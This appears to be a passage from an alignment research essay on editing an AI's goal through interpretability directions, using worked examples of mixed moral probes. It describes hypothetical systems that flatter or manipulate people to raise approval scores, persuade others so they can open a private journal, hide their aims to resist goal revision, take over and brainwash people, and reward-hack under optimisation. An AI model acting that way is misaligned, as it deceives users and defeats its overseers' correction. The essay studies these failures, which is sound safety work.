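Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical "brain-like AGI", published a similar plan in 2023. Such an AGI would have a world-model containing its concepts and a separate critic that rates each thought as good or bad, and it would act on highly rated thoughts. Byrnes summarises the plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The programmers would find the concept "human flourishing", give it a very high value in the critic, and stop the resulting desire from fading or any other desire from rivalling it.

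The plan assumes that programmers can edit the critic separately, that they can identify the right activations, and that the system learns the concept before it can resist the edit. Byrnes called the result "mediocre alignment" and did not claim the plan would work.

No one has carried out either proposal on a current language model. Researchers can edit single facts in such models, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. But when a reader asked about these methods, Wentworth answered that he had never imagined they would be enough.

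### The words or the thing

Byrnes suggested letting the system watch videos and recording which activations occur when a character says "human flourishing". He also raised the objection that those activations might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying the words in a video.

He proposed doing more interpretability work before changing any values. The programmers would study when the candidate activations occur and what they connect to. They would also make sure the system could distinguish what is real from what is only in a video, which might require giving it a robot body.

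Studying when the activations occur amounts to a dissociation test, but the original clips can't provide one. Someone says the words in every clip, so a detector of the words would do as well as a detector of flourishing. The programmers would need all four of these cases:

| | Nobody says "human flourishing" | Someone says it |
|---|---|---|
| People are thriving | A street festival | A guide showing visitors round a happy town |
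| People are suffering | A famine | A dictator describing the famine |

A direction for flourishing should respond to the examples in the top row, and a direction for the words should respond to those in the right-hand column. Byrnes has suggested labeling videos where flourishing occurs as well as videos where somebody says the words. Those labels would count the dictator as a positive example, so the resulting direction would be a mixture by design.

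Studying what the activations connect to is harder. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a toolkit for analysing reward models, the networks that score replies during training. In tests on two such models, a component's direct contribution to the score did not predict how much the score depended on it. The programmers would therefore have to intervene on the connections as well as trace them.

Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because a system can learn it by watching people. To find the concept "I am being helpful", the programmers would need examples of the system being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell whether it was pretending. The same problem arises in finding the model's own moral assessment. When a system watches people say "that was wrong", the programmers get plenty of examples of attributed claims, but none that they know the system endorses.

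In the comments, a reader compared the edited system to someone who mistakes a paper circle on the ceiling for the moon and therefore protects the paper. In reply, Byrnes distinguished three failures: valuing the wrong concept, letting short-term desires override long-term ones, and failing to get what one values because of ignorance or confusion. Further learning could correct ignorance but wouldn't replace a wrong concept with the right one, so a system that valued people saying "flourishing" would just get better at making them say it.

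The post also argues that a system that valued the moon wouldn't trick itself into accepting a paper moon, because it would judge any plan to do so by its present values. But this only helps if the programmers first attached the value to the real moon.

By 2025, Byrnes was more pessimistic, partly because "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", so people consult their own moral reactions when they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing. The system would have only learned associations, and these might conflict in a situation it had never met. Tests on familiar cases can't address this problem.

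Byrnes argues that bizarre science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to language models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This is his reply to the possible objection that models already give sensible answers about such scenarios. One reader of the 2025 post was less worried, arguing that models like Claude Opus can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions from their training. Both could be right, because Byrnes has much less familiar cases in mind.

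Byrnes also became more explicit about the limits of interpretability. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he lists four:

- Some learned skills may resist description, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
- Careful study of one concept doesn't scale easily to millions.
- The system keeps learning, so its concepts and desires keep changing.
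- A company that paused its system to re-examine it could lose to a less careful competitor.

He still supports interpretability as one part of a plan. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he doesn't know how to make a complicated idea, described in ordinary language, the goal of such a system. He is now much more pessimistic about these approaches than about borrowing from human social instincts.

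### Three wrong targets

Suppose the programmers want a system to do what is right, but the direction they choose tracks only one of the three verdicts.

If the mixed moral direction tracks speakers' attitudes, a system with that direction as its goal can satisfy the goal by earning praise. It could do this by acting well, but also by flattering people or hiding what it did. Byrnes imagines asking a powerful system for a safety plan. If its goal is for people to be pleased with the answer soon, it will try to convince them that the plan is correct, whether or not it is. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, it might take over and brainwash them.

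The speaker might not have to be a person. The emotion directions in Section 3 were much the same for the user and the assistant, so a similar direction for approval might respond when the system writes praise of itself. This is one reason for the system to learn the difference between events and mere text.

If the direction tracks popular opinion, anything most people approve of meets the goal. That would rule out most theft and cruelty, and changing most people's opinion is harder than changing one person's. But the system would go along with any wrong that was widely accepted. Byrnes gives "Slavery is fine" as an example of a disastrous philosophical error, and the system would accept slavery in a society where most people believed that. It would also have an incentive to change public opinion whenever that was easier than changing its plans. And most people have no opinion about a technology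 that doesn't exist yet, so the direction would have to extrapolate from older cases.

If the direction tracks the model's own assessment, a goal based on it will have the same faults as that assessment. Some of the models in Section 6 rated nearly everything acceptable on hard dilemmas, and a system with a goal based on their assessments would be just as lenient. People's disapproval wouldn't correct the system unless it changed the system's own assessment.

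The goal could also change with the persona. The preference direction in Section 5 partly followed whichever character the model was playing, so a prompt that cast the system as a sadist might give it a sadist's goal. If the system judges plans by its present standards, it should reject a plan to adopt a more permissive character to make its goal easier to meet. But if training has taught it to seek high readings later, it might accept the plan, because the permissive character would produce them.

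### A mixed direction as a goal

In Section 2, a researcher fitted a direction to popular opinion, and it gave each act the score *p* + 0.9*m* + 0.9*s*. Suppose this score becomes the goal of an agent on Owen's family computer. Owen asks it about his sister's weekend plans, which are in her private journal.

| Plan | Uncle | Town | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the journal although everyone objects | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2.8 |
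| Win over the uncle, then open it | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Win over the uncle and the town, then open it | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1.0 |
| Leave it closed although the uncle and the town object | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1.0 |
| Leave it closed with everyone's approval | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2.8 |

Changing the uncle's reaction from blame to praise adds 1.8 points, and having the town approve as well adds another 2. The score rises from −2.8 to +1.0 over the first three rows, even though the agent does the same thing to the sister in each and the model judges it wrong every time.

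The last plan still scores highest, so an agent that could choose freely among these five would leave the journal closed. A mixed goal therefore doesn't always lead to a bad choice, but it can when the best plan isn't available. If the uncle and the town already think that families should have no secrets, opening the journal scores +1.0 and leaving it closed scores −1.0, so the agent opens it.

The mixture can also fail if one part of it has no upper limit. Suppose every speaker who praises an act, not just one uncle, adds 0.9 to its score. An act that the town and the model both condemn starts at −1.9, but three admirers raise it to +0.8 and thirty raise it to +25.1. An act that the town and the model both approve scores only +1.9 without admirers.

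Replacing a bad act with a good one might reverse all three verdicts, which adds 5.6 points, while persuading the uncle adds 1.8. Persuasion therefore earns more points per unit of effort whenever it takes less than about a third as much effort as acting well (1.8 / 5.6 = 0.32), and sending a few flattering messages could easily take less than that.

The direction's accuracy on ordinary stories does not measure these harms. The verdicts of the uncle, the town and the model usually agree because they all depend on the same act. Once an agent can influence the uncle directly, his verdict no longer depends only on the act.

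### How selection finds the exceptions

A mixed score can fail even if nobody's opinion changes, because choosing the highest score can pick out a rare case where its parts diverge. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to a prompt, each scored as 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant property, here called appeal.

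| Reply | How often the model gives it | Quality | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C, the worst reply, has the highest score. But at these frequencies, the score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, so a researcher who checked ordinary replies would think the score worked well.

The damage appears only under strong optimisation. Suppose training multiplies each reply's frequency by *e*^(*β* × score) and then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%. A larger *β* means stronger optimisation.

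| *β* | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 120 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 0.74 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.43 |

Moderate optimisation improves the replies because it mostly replaces B with A. Stronger optimisation replaces A with C. If "appeal" were the user's approval, A might be an honest but slightly hurtful answer, and C might be flattery.

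Experiments with learned scores have produced the same rise and fall. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a system against a learned model of human preferences. The learned score kept rising, while true performance peaked and then declined. A second, fixed model stood in for people when measuring true performance, so the experiment was partly artificial. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that language models with this problem learn to look good to whoever is evaluating them, and rarely fail at the task altogether.

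Not every mixture fails like this. Suppose the three verdicts are graded instead of yes or no, follow a joint normal distribution, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. An option that scores four standard deviations above the mean on the mixture will then score, on average, 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on the model's own assessment, so selecting hard for the mixture would do almost no harm. Reply C is dangerous because its appeal is far out of proportion to its quality, and a test on common replies could easily miss it.

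### Could the mixture be good enough?

The bell-curve example supports the reply that the parts may agree closely enough for the mixture to be safe. A defender could go further and argue that a mixture is better than the model's own assessment, since the views of the uncle and the town can outweigh the model's when it is wrong. That is a good argument for using the mixture to judge acts that have already happened, but a weaker one for using it as a goal, because the system can then try to change what the uncle and the town think.

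How far the system searches also matters. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that much depends on which plans a system thinks of, whether it compares ten or a million. If it only considers ordinary plans, a mixed goal may rarely cause trouble. But people want powerful systems partly for solutions that nobody else would have thought of, and Byrnes sees no principled line between finding such a solution and exploiting a loophole.

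He also doubts that a system's simplest concept will be the one its programmers want. He thinks a system would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people visibly get annoyed when they catch it. "People will blame me for this" may likewise be easier to learn than "this is wrong".

A second reply is to combine probes. Byrnes has suggested setting a minimum for each score, or giving very high scores little extra credit, so that success on one measure can't make up for failure on another. This would work in Owen's case if there were a clean probe for each verdict. However many people the agent persuaded, the model's own verdict would stay at −1, so the agent couldn't open the journal.

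With mixed probes it would fail. Call the three readings *P*, *M* and *S*, from probes built with the town's, the model's and the uncle's labels. For the plan that wins over everyone and opens the journal, they are

*P* = 1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0

*M* = −1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

*S* = 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.0.

All three are positive, including the one from the probe that was meant to track the model's own assessment. Subtraction works better than voting here, because solving the three equations gives

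*m* ≈ 6.8*M* − 3.2*P* − 3.2*S*,

which is about −1, the correct verdict. The price is that small, independent errors in the three readings become about eight times as large. The programmers would also need to know the weights, which they could estimate only from cases where the verdicts differ.

A third reply is that programmers can check an edit and revise it. Wentworth expected programmers to retarget the search repeatedly during training. Byrnes agrees that it works well today to watch a system, turn it off when it misbehaves and try again.

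A mixed goal would be unusually hard to catch this way. The mixed score and the model's own verdict have opposite signs only when the uncle and the town both disagree with the model. So if the agent does something the model would call wrong, the speaker and most people approve of it. Reviewers who share the majority's views would see nothing to correct. They would have to ask the model for its own assessment in a separate conversation and compare that with what the agent did.

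Byrnes expects revision to fail eventually for a different reason. A system that plans well enough will anticipate that its programmers might change its goal, and may plan ways to prevent this, perhaps by hiding what it is trying to do. He considers this a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

Automatically revising the goal brings back the first wrong target, because desires that keep adjusting to human feedback will drift towards whatever produces good feedback, including forcing people to give it. If the programmers freeze the system's desires instead, any error in the original direction stays. Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

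### Why steering is not a goal edit

In the steering experiments described earlier, some directions changed a model's judgments and choices, but a mixed direction could do this too (see Section 2).

Steering also differs from what Wentworth and Byrnes propose. When Gilg and colleagues added a preference direction to the passage about an executive's illegal tip, Gemma stopped objecting to it. This changed how the model evaluated a text it was given. If the same direction were the model's goal, the model would look for plans that scored highly on it, and might bring about situations like the one in the passage. Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction to one run of the model, and nothing in the experiment searches thousands of plans for an exception like reply C.

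Removing the preference direction barely changed Gemma's choices, so the model's goals may not be there. Programmers who wrote a new goal into that direction might leave the old ones in place.

A researcher could get closer to a goal edit without a new kind of system. She could have a model propose many plans for Owen's request, pick the plan that scores highest on a moral direction, and ask the model in a new conversation whether that plan is wrong. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 proposals would show whether the model's assessment of the chosen plan keeps improving or starts to get worse.

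*Features as Rewards* (2026) goes further by using probe readings as rewards in training, which puts optimisation pressure on a direction. But if the probe reads the model being trained, training could also raise the score by changing the activations without improving the behaviour. Selecting among finished plans avoids this problem because the model stays the same. Some of the plans should involve talking to the uncle first, because changing his opinion may be the easiest way to raise the score and the test would otherwise miss it.
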